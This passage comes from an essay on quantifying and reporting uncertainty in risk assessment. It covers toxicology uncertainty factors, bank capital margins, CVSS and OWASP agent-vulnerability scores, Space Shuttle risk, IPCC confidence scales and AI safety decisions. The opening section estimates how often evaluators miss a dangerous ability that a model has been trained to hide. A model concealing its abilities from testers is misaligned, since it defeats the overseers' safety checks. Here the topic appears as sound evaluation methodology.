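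For dangers on the list, a company could do better than guess. It could train copies of a model to hide a dangerous ability and count how often its testers fail to notice. Suppose they miss it in 3 copies out of 20, or 15%, and never raise a false alarm. If they thought beforehand that a new model had a 10% chance of having the ability, and then found no sign of it, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

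(0.10 × 0.15) / (0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 1) = about 1.6%

The company still can't rule the danger out, but it can now compare a figure with the cost of a precaution. A figure of 1.6% justifies the $50 million filter in the earlier example but not withholding the model. The figure is only as reliable as the experiment, though, and an ability that a company hid on purpose may be easier to find than one that a model hides by itself.

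## What happens where a score is multiplied because data are missing?

AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much to allow for what they don't know. Toxicologists have used fixed numbers for this since 1954, when Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed limiting people's intake of a food additive to a hundredth of a dose that does animals no harm. Banks, software security teams and space engineers now make allowances for missing knowledge in quite different ways.

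### Uncertainty factors for chemicals

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a longer version of the 1954 rule to set a reference dose, a daily amount that people could probably take in for a lifetime without appreciable harm. Toxicologists start from a dose in a study, usually of animals, that caused no harm or only a small, specified effect. They then divide it by an uncertainty factor for each gap between the study and the people they want to protect. EPA's *A Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes* (2002) discusses five gaps:

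| Gap | Usual factor |
|---|---|
| From animals to people | 10 |
| From typical people to sensitive ones | 10 |
| From a short study to lifetime exposure | Up to 10 |
| From the lowest dose that did harm to one that did none | Up to 10 |
| Missing studies, for example on reproduction | Up to 10 |

These are defaults, typically 10 or 3, for use when nobody has data on the particular chemical, according to guidance from FEMA, the US emergency management agency. If researchers have measured how differently rats and people process a chemical, toxicologists can use that result instead.

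EPA's 2005 assessment of toluene, a solvent in paint thinner, shows how the factors work together. Rats that swallowed toluene for 13 weeks developed heavier kidneys, and from this study EPA calculated a starting dose of 238 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight. It divided by 10 for the step from rats to people, by 10 for differences between people, by 10 because 13 weeks is much shorter than a lifetime, and by 3 for missing studies:

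238 / (10 × 10 × 10 × 3) = 238 / 3,000 = about 0.08

For a 70-kilogram adult, the starting dose would be about 17 grams a day and the reference dose is 5.6 milligrams a day. EPA was already cautious in setting the starting dose of 238 milligrams per kilogram, because it used the lower confidence limit of its estimate.

A reference dose is a limit that regulators use to decide, for example, how much of a chemical to allow in drinking water. Assessors calculate a risk score by dividing people's actual exposure by the reference dose, and a score above 1 is a cause for concern. Someone who takes in 0.04 milligrams of toluene per kilogram of body weight a day scores 0.5, but would score 0.00017 without the uncertainty factors.

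Only part of that increase is for ignorance. Some of it covers real differences in people's sensitivity, which further research won't reduce. The factors for a short study and for missing studies could shrink once someone runs the studies. EPA publishes the breakdown, but the 0.08 alone doesn't show it.

No one can say how cautious the 0.08 is, either. The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) notes that the accuracy of uncertainty factors is largely unknown, so the uncertainty in a reference dose generally can't be quantified. A factor of 10 can be too small. Rats tolerate far more than ten times the dose of thalidomide that caused birth defects in people, so dividing a rat dose by 10 would still have left pregnant women in danger. For other chemicals, people may be no more sensitive than rats, which would make the factor of 10 unnecessary.

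EPA's 2002 review also recommends that the factors for one chemical multiply to no more than 3,000, and that EPA not set a reference dose if four or more of the gaps each need a full factor of 10. Toluene is at the 3,000 limit. A chemical with one more serious gap than toluene would get no reference dose, which seems sensible, since dividing by 30,000 would produce a figure that came mostly from the default factors.

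### How cautious steps compound

Several cautious steps can together produce a result far more cautious than anyone intended. Suppose three things about a system are uncertain, and each multiplies the harm by an unknown factor. The factors are independent and lognormally distributed (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale). Each has a median of 1, so it is as likely to reduce the harm as to increase it, but it has a 5% chance of being above 10.

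An assessor who wants to be 95% sure of not understating the harm might set each factor at its 95th percentile, which is 10, and multiply the harm by 1,000. But it would take unusual bad luck for all three factors to be that high at once. On a logarithmic scale, the spread of a product of independent factors grows only with the square root of their number. The 95th percentile of the product is therefore

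10^√3 = about 54

The assessor who multiplies by 1,000 is about 99.8% sure of not understating the harm, and is using a figure nearly 19 times higher than the one they wanted. The gap grows quickly as they add steps:

| Number of factors | Each at its 95th percentile | 95th percentile of the product | Average of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 100 | 26 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 54 | 19 |
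| 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 50 |

Expected harm depends on the last column. With three factors, ignorance justifies multiplying the median figure by 19, but not by 1,000.

The calculation fails if the factors rise and fall together. An unrealistic test environment might lead testers to underestimate how often an AI agent misbehaves, how much damage it does and how often the damage goes unnoticed. In the extreme case, where one hidden cause drives all three factors, the 95th percentile of the product is 1,000. A critic therefore has to show that the gaps are at least partly independent before calling a chain of cautious steps excessive.

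For chemicals, the table is only an illustration, because nobody knows which percentile a default factor of 10 represents. *Bayesian methods for uncertainty factor application for derivation of reference values* says that in 2014 the US National Research Council suggested a Bayesian approach to the factors. With that approach, toxicologists could replace each fixed factor with a distribution and multiply the distributions, as in the third column, but they would need enough data on past chemicals to estimate the distributions.

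### A margin that shrinks with the data

Banks have more of the data that toxicologists lack, because loans regularly go bad. Large European banks can use their own estimates of how often borrowers default to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. A low estimate saves a bank money, so its regulator has good reason to prefer errors on the high side.

The European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation makes these banks add a margin of conservatism to their estimates, "related to the expected range of estimation errors". The margin must be larger where the data and methods are less satisfactory. The details are in EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), from the European Banking Authority. (PD is the probability of default, and LGD is the share of a loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults.)

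Under the guidelines, a bank first lists the flaws in its data and methods, along with changes, such as looser lending standards, that make its past a poor guide to the future. If a flaw biases the estimate in a known direction, the bank corrects the estimate up or down. It then adds a margin for the remaining uncertainty, including the ordinary statistical error of a limited sample. The bank has to record the correction and the margin separately so that a supervisor can still see the best estimate. It must also work on fixing the flaws instead of just relying on a bigger margin.

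Here is a simplified example for the statistical part. A bank has 1,000 similar borrowers, and 20 of them default in a year, which is 2%. If defaults are independent, the standard error is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = about 0.44 percentage points

The bank adds 1.28 standard errors to be roughly 90% confident that it isn't underestimating the rate, which gives 2.57%. With 10,000 borrowers and 200 defaults, the best estimate is still 2%, but the standard error falls to 0.14 points and the bank uses 2.18%. The margin therefore shrinks as evidence accumulates, whereas a factor of 10 in toxicology stays the same until someone has enough evidence to replace it.

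Someone still has to choose the formula's confidence level, because statistics can't determine it. The smaller bank would use 2.30% at 75% confidence and 2.73% at 95%. Many borrowers also default together in a recession, so one good year with 1,000 borrowers is weaker evidence about the long-run rate than it would be if defaults were independent.

*The Estimation Risk and the IRB Supervisory Formula*, an EBA staff paper, proposes sizing the correction for estimation error to meet the regulators' capital target. Regulators want a bank to hold enough capital for all but a very small fraction of possible years. If the bank treats its estimated default rate as exact, its capital will fall short more often than that. The correction brings the probability of a shortfall back to the intended level. As with agent D earlier, uncertainty about the rate makes clusters of failures more likely, so a margin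 calculated this way isn't an extra penalty for ignorance.

Margins can compound in banking too. A bank's expected loss on a credit line is the probability of default, times the share of the debt lost, times the amount the customer will owe at the time of default. With estimates of 2%, 40% and €100,000, the expected loss is €800. If the bank raises each estimate by 20%, the expected loss rises 73%, to €1,382.

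### Blank fields in security scores

Organisations usually have more known software flaws than they can fix at once, and many of them use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide where to start. It gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. A company that has no information for some of the fields can leave them blank, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the official specification, has a rule for each kind of blank:

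| Field | What a blank counts as |
|---|---|
| Whether anyone has attacked the flaw | Attacked, the worst case |
| How badly the organisation needs the system to be secure | High, the worst case |
| How local conditions change the flaw's basic features | No change |
| Supplementary details, such as danger to people | No effect on the score |

So a blank raises the score only in the two cases where a reader would otherwise have to guess how likely an attack is or how much is at stake.

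A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control of a system, without spreading to others, scores 9.3 ("critical") both when criminals are already exploiting it and when nobody has checked. If a security team checks and finds no attacks and no published method, the score falls to 8.1 ("high"). FIRST therefore distinguishes finding nothing from not looking, which is better than treating both as good news.

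But assuming the worst is wrong for most flaws, because attackers exploit only a small share of published ones. A company that leaves the field blank for all 500 of its flaws scores every one as if it were under attack, so the scores don't help it find the few that are. In a later guide for organisations that use the scores, FIRST strongly recommends filling in the missing information. It also wants people to report, alongside each score, which groups of fields it is based on, for example by labelling a score CVSS-B if it uses only the flaw's basic features, which is a limited form of separate reporting.

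Version 3.1 had a field for confidence that the flaw existed and that the technical details were right. Low confidence cut the score by up to 8%, so a flaw looked less severe when less was known about it. A blank field, however, counted as full confidence. Version 4 removed the field. *All you need is exploit maturity*, a blog post by the security company Finite State, explains that people had almost always entered the same value.

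The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) goes furthest in raising scores when data are missing. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, its staff assume the worst when a software maker announces a flaw but withholds details, and they give a flaw with no details a score of 10.0. This may encourage the maker to disclose more, but until it does, an undocumented flaw that could be minor ranks above a fully documented one that scores 9.3. NVD says that CVSS, the scoring system it uses, measures severity and "is not a measure of risk", but a busy security team will probably still address the highest-scoring flaws first.

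### Points for opacity in AI agents

A newer scheme does something similar for AI agents. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, released version 0.8 of its agent scoring system in March 2026. The system starts from a flaw's CVSS score and adds to it for features of the agent that could make the flaw more dangerous.

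OWASP lists ten such features, including autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory. Two of them are opacity and non-determinism, meaning that the agent can behave differently when it gets the same input. Each feature scores 0, 0.5 or 1. An agent gets a full point for opacity if nobody can trace why it acted, and a full point for non-determinism if its behaviour varies a lot and has only weak limits. The uplift is

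(10 − CVSS score) × (total points / 10) × threat multiplier

The threat multiplier is 1 for a flaw that criminals are exploiting and 0.5 for one with no known method of attack, but an assessor with no information uses 0.97. The assessor then reduces the total by up to a third if the agent has good safeguards, but makes no reduction without evidence that they work.

In one of OWASP's examples, a malicious message passes through a customer service agent and makes other agents fail. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1 and the agents get 8 points out of 10, including full points for opacity and non-determinism:

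7.1 + 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 9.35, which rounds to 9.4

That makes it "critical". With no points for opacity or non-determinism, it would score 8.8, which is only "high".

These points are partly for ignorance. If an agent keeps no usable records, its owner will take longer to notice an attack and repair the damage, so opacity increases the harm itself. The missing records also leave an assessor guessing, and the score doesn't separate this uncertainty from the added harm. The points for non-determinism mostly reflect chance rather than ignorance. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction at random in 1% of attempts is harder to test than one that obeys it every time, but it is also harder to exploit. OWASP's scheme only ever raises the score for non-determinism.

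The formula also makes a point for opacity worth less as the underlying flaw gets worse, because it can only fill the remaining space below 10. A full point adds almost 0.8 to a flaw that starts at 2 and less than 0.06 to one that starts at 9.4. The effect on a set of scores is easy to see in OWASP's first five examples:

| Example | CVSS score | OWASP score |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of tools | 9.4 | 9.9 |
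| Leftover administrator access | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| Failures that spread between agents | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Takeover of a coordinating agent | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| Impersonation | 7.4 | 9.3 |

Two of the five flaws were critical before the uplift, and all five are critical after it. OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so the five flaws now have the same priority. Every example got full marks for opacity, which contributed to this, although autonomy and the other features contributed more. OWASP describes the one-third limit on the reduction for safeguards as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report results. It will need the same kind of evidence for the points.

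### The Space Shuttle

Before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA managers put the probability of an accident at 1 in 100,000, according to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. The paper attributes the Shuttle's dangerous design to NASA's earlier decision to stop doing risk analysis. NASA eventually had enough experience to see how far off its estimates had been.

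Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, took a risk model that included the lessons of 30 years of flights and used it to work out the danger at earlier dates. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, set these results beside estimates from the time:

| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew on a flight |
|---|---|
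| Engineering judgement, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| An analysis that made more use of failure data, 1983 | About 1 in 35 |
| Partial risk model, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| Similar model, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Full risk models, 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Hindsight, for the first flight in 1981 | 1 in 12 |

The hindsight figure is also an estimate, and may be somewhat high. Hamlin found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, so at 1 in 12 per flight, the Shuttle had only about a 12% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a disaster. It completed them, and Benjamin and colleagues partly blame what followed on overconfidence from such successes.

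To find out how much risk a careful analyst would have missed, Benjamin and colleagues removed from the hindsight model what NASA had learned from Challenger and from the loss of Columbia in 2003. Before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, the real risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time, and before the 87th flight it was about three times. Engineers had known about the causes of both accidents, a seal that could fail in the cold and foam that broke off the fuel tank, but had underestimated how dangerous they were, so the paper refers to "underappreciated" as well as unknown risks.

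Other rockets show a similar pattern. About 28% of the first few launches of 19 systems introduced between 1957 and 1999 failed to reach orbit, compared with a long-run average of 7%. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely explain that risk models usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flights have exposed its early faults. Cross and Vesely instead estimate a new rocket's risk from the record of earlier new rockets, starting with the first flight.

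NASA's system safety handbook calls for a margin between the calculated risk and the highest risk that a programme may accept. Leaving out this margin amounts to assuming that the analysts have missed very little. Suppose a new spacecraft has a limit of 1 in 100 and a calculated risk of 1 in 300. If analyses of similar craft missed enough to make the true risk five times the calculated one, the new craft's risk is closer to 1 in 60, which exceeds the limit. If the factor was two, the risk is 1 in 150, which is within the limit. Because NASA puts the margin between the score and the limit, a reader can see the calculated risk, the factor and the limit separately. Benjamin and colleagues point out that engineers have long had to keep reserves for cost and weight, but that official policies didn't require one for calculated risk.

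A factor estimated from past errors is much better justified than a round number. If similar analyses have understated the risk by a factor of five on average, multiplying by five corrects a known bias, and a Bayesian would do the same. The evidence for five is thin, since it comes from one vehicle and two accidents, and people are more likely to study programmes that had disasters. The factor also applies only to a detailed analysis. Multiplying the managers' 1 in 100,000 by five gives 1 in 20,000, which is still far too low.

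An AI developer could build a factor like this by comparing the failure rates it predicts before each release with the rates it finds afterwards. That could work for common failures such as deleted files, but not for catastrophes, because there is no record of them to compare with.

### Nichols and Zeckhauser's objection

In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argue that cautious risk estimates can make people less safe. Caution raises the estimates most for the least understood dangers, so regulators spend money on them that would have prevented more harm elsewhere.

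Suppose a town can afford to remove only one of two contaminants from its water. Scientists have studied the first for decades and expect it to make 10 people ill each year. They know little about the second and expect it to cause 1 illness a year, an average that already includes the possibility that it is much more harmful. To adjust for missing data, an agency multiplies the first figure by 1.5 and the second by 30. The town compares the adjusted figures of 15 and 30, removes the second contaminant, and prevents an expected 1 illness a year instead of 10.

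If the town had seen the original figures, it might still have wanted to spend something on the second contaminant, perhaps to study it. Nichols and Zeckhauser want assessors to report expected values and leave any extra caution to the officials making the decision, who can apply it openly and answer for it. Caution hidden in a score also favours whatever is already in use. A new pesticide with missing studies can look worse than an old one that scientists know to be harmful. Similarly, applying the strong precautionary principle tends to leave out the danger of doing without something new.

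The objection is strong when people use scores to rank dangers, as security teams do with CVSS. It is weaker when a regulator only has to set a limit for one chemical, because the regulator isn't dividing money among several dangers. Even then, too strict a limit does harm, for example by closing a well that was safe to drink from.

Regulators can reply that a fixed factor is quick, which matters to an agency with thousands of chemicals to assess and few toxicologists. It is also predictable, so a manufacturer knows in advance what factor will apply if a study is missing, and this can affect whether it runs the study. The European Banking Authority also seems to value simplicity, since EBA (2026) includes a simplified approach to the margin of conservatism among its ideas for easing the rules on banks' own estimates.

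A strong argument for a fixed factor is that it is hard to argue down. A company can hire experts to dispute every assumption behind a best estimate, and it usually knows more about its product than the regulator does. In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, the US Congress required EPA to apply an extra tenfold margin when it limits pesticide residues in food, to protect infants and children. EPA may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it will be safe for them. A manufacturer therefore has to produce data to get rid of the factor, and can't do so just by arguing that 10 is arbitrary, although it is.

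This reply justifies using a default factor but not hiding it. EPA can defend a tenfold margin just as firmly if it publishes the best estimate next to it. The town in the example would then know which contaminant was making more people ill.

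## How do assessments report confidence apart from likelihood?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the best-known system for publishing an estimate and a separate grade for the evidence behind it. Its authors describe findings as different as a measured rise in temperature and the future of the Antarctic ice sheet, so they need words that mean the same thing in every chapter. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules, which authors also used for the Sixth Assessment Report of 2021 to 2023.

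### The IPCC's scales

Assessment teams grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They grade the agreement as low, medium or high. They can then combine the two grades into a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. There is no formula for this, so two teams that both have medium evidence and high agreement may choose different levels. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, teams report those two grades without a confidence level.

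Likelihood has its own scale, and each term on it stands for a range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to interpret confidence as a probability and not to use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. The uniform prior gave agent B a 50% failure rate before any tests, but an IPCC author who knew that little would have to write "limited evidence" instead of 50%.

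What authors may report depends on how much they know. If they understand a process poorly, they give only the grades for evidence and agreement. If they know the direction of a change or its rough size, they can add a confidence level. If they can work out a probability, they give a likelihood, but their confidence in it should be high or very high. They don't have to state that confidence, so a likelihood given alone is supposed to imply at least high confidence.

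Under these rules, testers could publish a failure rate for agent A after its 1,000 runs, at least for the mock office, but not for B after its ten. B would get no score, so ignorance could neither raise the score nor be reported beside it. This keeps testers from presenting a hunch as a measurement. But a company that has to decide about B still needs an estimate, and if the testers don't supply one, someone who knows less will have to.

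### One finding, term by term

The Sixth Assessment Report updated the panel's 2013 estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

| What the authors wrote | What it means |
|---|---|
| Best estimate of 3°C | The single figure they would choose |
| Likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C | At least a 66% chance that the true value is in this range |
| High confidence in that range | The evidence is strong and largely agrees |
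| Very likely range of 2°C to 5°C | At least a 90% chance that the true value is in this range |
| High confidence in the 2°C end, medium confidence in the 5°C end | They have better evidence against very low values than against very high ones |

Read strictly, the 2010 rules don't allow the last row, because a likelihood needs at least high confidence and the 5°C end has only medium. Making an exception was probably right, since warming above 5°C would do the most damage and leaving out the upper end would have left planners without information about it.

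The likely range from 2013, 1.5°C to 4.5°C, also had high confidence. The new range is half as wide, so scientists had learned a great deal, but the confidence level is the same. When authors use new evidence to make a more precise claim, the confidence level may not change. It therefore describes the support for one particular claim, not how much people know about the subject.

### When ignorance still changes the numbers

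IPCC reports sometimes lower a stated likelihood to account for ignorance. For the highest-emissions scenario in the Fifth Assessment Report, 90% of the spread of climate model results fell between 2.6°C and 4.8°C of warming by late this century. Taken at face value, that would make the range "very likely". The report called it only "likely", because the models might share errors that their spread doesn't show.

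This adjustment raised the chance of warming outside the range from 10% to as much as 34%. If the extra doubt applies equally in both directions, the chance of more than 4.8°C rises from 5% to as much as 17%, and the chance of less than 2.6°C rises by the same amount, so the adjustment treats good and bad surprises alike. It has the same justification as adding the chance that a safety argument is wrong.

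The Fourth Assessment Report took a more dangerous approach to sea level. In 2007, it projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out the possibility that ice sheets would start flowing into the sea much faster, because too little was known about it. The report disclosed this omission, in what *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, calls "a wispy, flagging gesture". Despite the disclosure, a sea wall designed for a rise of 59 centimetres would not account for the least understood part of the danger.

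For very high emissions, the Sixth Assessment Report gives a likely sea level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100. It adds, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres cannot be ruled out, because scientists still understand ice sheets poorly. The report gives no probability for the 2 metre rise, but an engineer can still work out what it would do to a sea wall and what a higher wall would cost.

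### What authors do with the scales

In 2020, Scott Janzwood published a count of the official uncertainty terms in three IPCC special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on oceans and ice. The summaries for policymakers in the land and ocean reports had about 11 terms a page, up from an average of 4.3 in the Fourth Assessment Report's summaries. Confidence terms made up 94% of the total in the land summary and 98.5% in the ocean summary.

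The grades for evidence and agreement were common in the chapters but made up at most 1.5% of the terms in any of the three summaries. Terms for low certainty also nearly disappeared between the chapters and the summaries. Janzwood interviewed 12 authors and two officials, who said that space in a summary is scarce and that governments, which have to approve it, may ask why it includes weak findings. One author imagined governments saying, "Tell us the things you know, not the things you don't know." The 2010 rules also limit the use of low and very low confidence, reserving them for areas of major concern.

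A minister who reads only the summary will therefore see mostly medium- and high-confidence findings, and may conclude that scientists know most of what matters. A summary of AI risks could mislead readers in the same way. If it includes only dangers with good evidence, it will omit the ones that worry people because the evidence is poor.

In the interviews, authors also disagreed about what the terms mean. Most treated confidence as a conversion of the evidence and agreement grades. Two thought it added something, because stating a confidence level meant personally standing behind the finding. One author said "very confident" and "very likely" were the same in practice. Another said a team had lowered its confidence in its glacier projections to medium because the models were fairly simple, but hadn't done this consistently. Some teams added the terms only after they had written the text.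 Authors mostly blamed a lack of time, since they do IPCC work on top of their normal jobs.

Governments also dispute how assessments use the scales. According to *Uncertainty*, at the 2021 meeting that approved the summary on physical science, Saudi Arabia's delegation objected to the word "dominant" because it wasn't on an official scale. The chapter contends that the delegation used demands for quantification partly to slow the meeting down. Germany wanted stronger wording, and asked why the summary called it only "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean surface, when it could state this as fact. The authors replied that natural variation could temporarily hide the difference. The 2010 rules allow plain statements of fact where the evidence is overwhelming, but someone still has to decide when a finding should be stated as fact rather than with "very high confidence".

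### Exceptionally unlikely, with low confidence

An assessment might call a disaster "exceptionally unlikely" but have low confidence in that judgment. *Financial climate risk* (2024), a review of research on climate and finance, reports that James Risbey and Milind Kandlikar identified combinations like this as confusing in 2007. A very high or very low probability is a strong claim, and low confidence seems to contradict it.

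The philosopher Nicolas Wüthrich has described two ways in which authors understand the likelihood and confidence scales. Some use them interchangeably, choosing likelihood when they have numbers and confidence when they don't. For these authors, reporting both for the same finding is close to a contradiction. Others, probably the majority, use likelihood for what a model or statistical analysis found and confidence for how far they trust that finding. Reporting both then makes sense, but the likelihood they report isn't what they themselves believe.

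Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at 1%. The authors are 70% sure that the model is sound, and think that the chance would be 20% if it isn't. Their own probability is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%

The model's 1% estimate falls under "exceptionally unlikely", while the authors' own estimate of 6.7% is only "very unlikely". If they publish the 1% with a low-confidence label, each reader has to guess the 6.7%, though the authors are much better placed to estimate it.

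Risbey and Kandlikar recommend making a statement only as precise as the knowledge behind it. Assessors who can't defend 6.7% could say "below 20%", or only that the risk is increasing. The 2010 rules take a similar approach and cite an earlier paper the two wrote with Suraje Dessai. Their recommendation also fits Hill's model, which pairs wider ranges with higher confidence.

The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn have a more basic objection. They see no reason to forbid reading confidence as a probability, since to a Bayesian, confidence that a finding is true is a probability. They are right if "high confidence" means that a finding is probably true, but their objection is weaker if it means that there is a lot of good evidence, which is closer to Keynes's idea of weight. Mastrandrea and colleagues define the term as confidence in the validity of a finding, based on evidence and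 agreement, which can be read either way.

In 2017, Katharine Mach and colleagues proposed dropping the confidence scale and replacing the grid of evidence and agreement with five levels of scientific understanding. This would remove most of the overlap between confidence and likelihood, because "good understanding" sounds much less like a probability than "high confidence". Janzwood preferred to keep the scales for now. He wanted authors to name the model behind each likelihood, avoid likelihoods from models they don't trust, and state their confidence in the finding separately.

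IPCC member governments agreed the outlines of the Seventh Assessment Report's three main volumes in February 2025. In October 2026, they failed for the sixth time running to agree when to publish the reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* proposes changing how confidence is rated for evidence on whether climate policies have worked. IPCC authors would base their confidence on systematic reviews, which collect and grade all the studies on a question by a published method, so that another team could repeat the rating. Where no such review exists, they would follow interim steps. This would deal with the inconsistency between teams, but it wouldn't settle how confidence relates to likelihood.

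### Medicine, intelligence and engineering

Other fields have divided the work differently:

| System | What the score measures | Confidence rating | What weak evidence can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Probability | Five levels | Whether authors give a probability, and sometimes its size |
| GRADE | Size of a treatment's effect | Four levels | The strength of the recommendation |
| US intelligence | Probability | Usually three levels | The confidence level |
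| Aven's strength of knowledge | Probability and severity | Three levels | In some versions, the decision rule or the score |

Medical panels use GRADE to judge the evidence for a treatment. A panel might report that a drug prevents 20 deaths per 1,000 patients and rate the certainty of that figure as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the grade for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or signs that researchers left some results unpublished. They can raise it for a few reasons, such as a very large effect.

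The grade doesn't change the estimate of 20 deaths. But a doctor who sees a wide confidence interval marked "low certainty" and mentally widens it further may be counting the same imprecision twice, because imprecision both widens the interval and lowers the grade.

The grade affects what the panel recommends. Low certainty should normally lead to a conditional recommendation rather than a strong one, with some exceptions, such as when a treatment might save someone who would otherwise die. But in 2014, Paul Alexander and colleagues examined 289 strong recommendations by the World Health Organization and found that more than half had evidence of low or very low certainty. Some of them may have been justified, but a low confidence rating clearly doesn't prevent strong recommendations when panels are free to work around it.

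US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which assigns probability ranges to seven likelihood terms, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). It forbids them to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two. Analysts can write that an attack is likely, and say in another sentence that they have low confidence because they rely on a single source.

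The rule that confidence and likelihood belong in separate sentences is hard to follow. In January 2025, the CIA said that it assessed with low confidence that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one. The agency needed to report both which way it leaned and how weak its grounds were, and it put them in one sentence, from which many people would remember only which way it leaned.

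Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser have argued that intelligence analysts use "confidence" for at least three things: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ, and how far new information might change the estimate. The third is especially useful to someone who can wait, but it isn't clear from the words "low confidence" alone. In the disaster example, the 6.7% estimate would fall to 1% if a check showed that the model was sound and rise to 20% if it showed that the model wasn't. If the check takes a month and the decision can wait, the size of that possible change is a good reason to do it.

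Engineers have a similar rating from Aven. His discussion paper with colleagues judged the strength of knowledge by four factors: assumptions, data, expert agreement and understanding. He and Roger Flage had already published criteria in 2009 for rating that knowledge strong, moderate or weak. A serious failure on any one of the four factors makes it weak. Few estimates of catastrophic risk from AI would rate above weak, so the rating would barely distinguish between them.

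An assessor can colour each risk on an ordinary risk matrix to show how strong the knowledge behind it is. This is a very simple way to report ignorance separately, but some versions also let ignorance affect the decision or the grade. In one, a company may accept a risk just below its limit only if the knowledge is strong. In another, a risk with extreme possible consequences can get the top grade either because it is fairly probable or because people know little about it. Readers then can't tell from the grade which reason applies, although the colour was meant to make that distinction clear.

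### Proposals for AI

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to an IPCC report on AI. A large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published it in January 2025. That edition described the main gaps in the evidence for each risk in ordinary prose and did not grade its findings on fixed scales, as the IPCC does. Prose can explain a gap better than a grade can, but readers can't easily use it to compare the evidence for two risks, or for the same risk a year later.

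*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines how studies of bias in AI hiring tools report uncertainty. Only one of 21 common measures of fairness could express uncertainty as a probability. Three quarters of the time, researchers gave no estimate of how much their results might vary.

Greater variability can raise or lower the chance of a bad result, depending on the average. Under a rule of thumb from US employment practice, a hiring tool's results count as unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. Suppose this ratio averages 0.85 for one tool and follows a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the ratio has about a 16% chance of falling below 0.8 in a given use. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance is 31%. For a tool that averages 0.75, the same increase in variability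 lowers the chance of an unfair result from 84% to 69%. A fixed penalty for variability would therefore be wrong for the second tool.

That variability is a matter of chance. Wilson and colleagues point out that there is also ignorance about the threshold, because nobody has shown that 0.8 identifies unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9. Testing the tool on another 10,000 applications would give a better estimate of its ratio but wouldn't reduce that ignorance.

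Wilson and colleagues suggest expressing ignorance as an interval, such as a 25% to 50% chance that a model gives inaccurate information. They compare 25% to the chance of two heads in two coin tosses, and 50% to the chance of heads in one. Assessors would then rate the strength of the knowledge behind the interval. A weak rating isn't a criticism of the assessor, because a careful team with little data will get a worse rating than a team that has plenty of data but hides its assumptions, even though the careful team may do better work. Wilson and colleagues also propose an AI Risk Report Card to present the results in a standard form. The card is a first draft, and they say researchers still need to test whether it helps anyone.

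A confidence rating describes the evidence, but the decision-maker may not understand that evidence. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues want the decision-maker to sign a statement that they understand enough to make the decision. The statement must cover the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the purpose of the decision, and the reasons for choosing it over a different one. For each part, the decision-maker says whether they could explain and defend it themselves or are relying on somebody else. They may rely on an expert if they explain why they trust that expert.

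The statement includes a list of what the decision-maker doesn't understand. Each entry answers two questions: how well do they grasp this, and does the decision depend on it? For agent A, whose runs all took place in a mock office, two entries might look like this:

| What they don't fully understand | How well they grasp it | Does the decision depend on it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the testing software works inside | Only what it is for | No, only its results matter | Record the gap |
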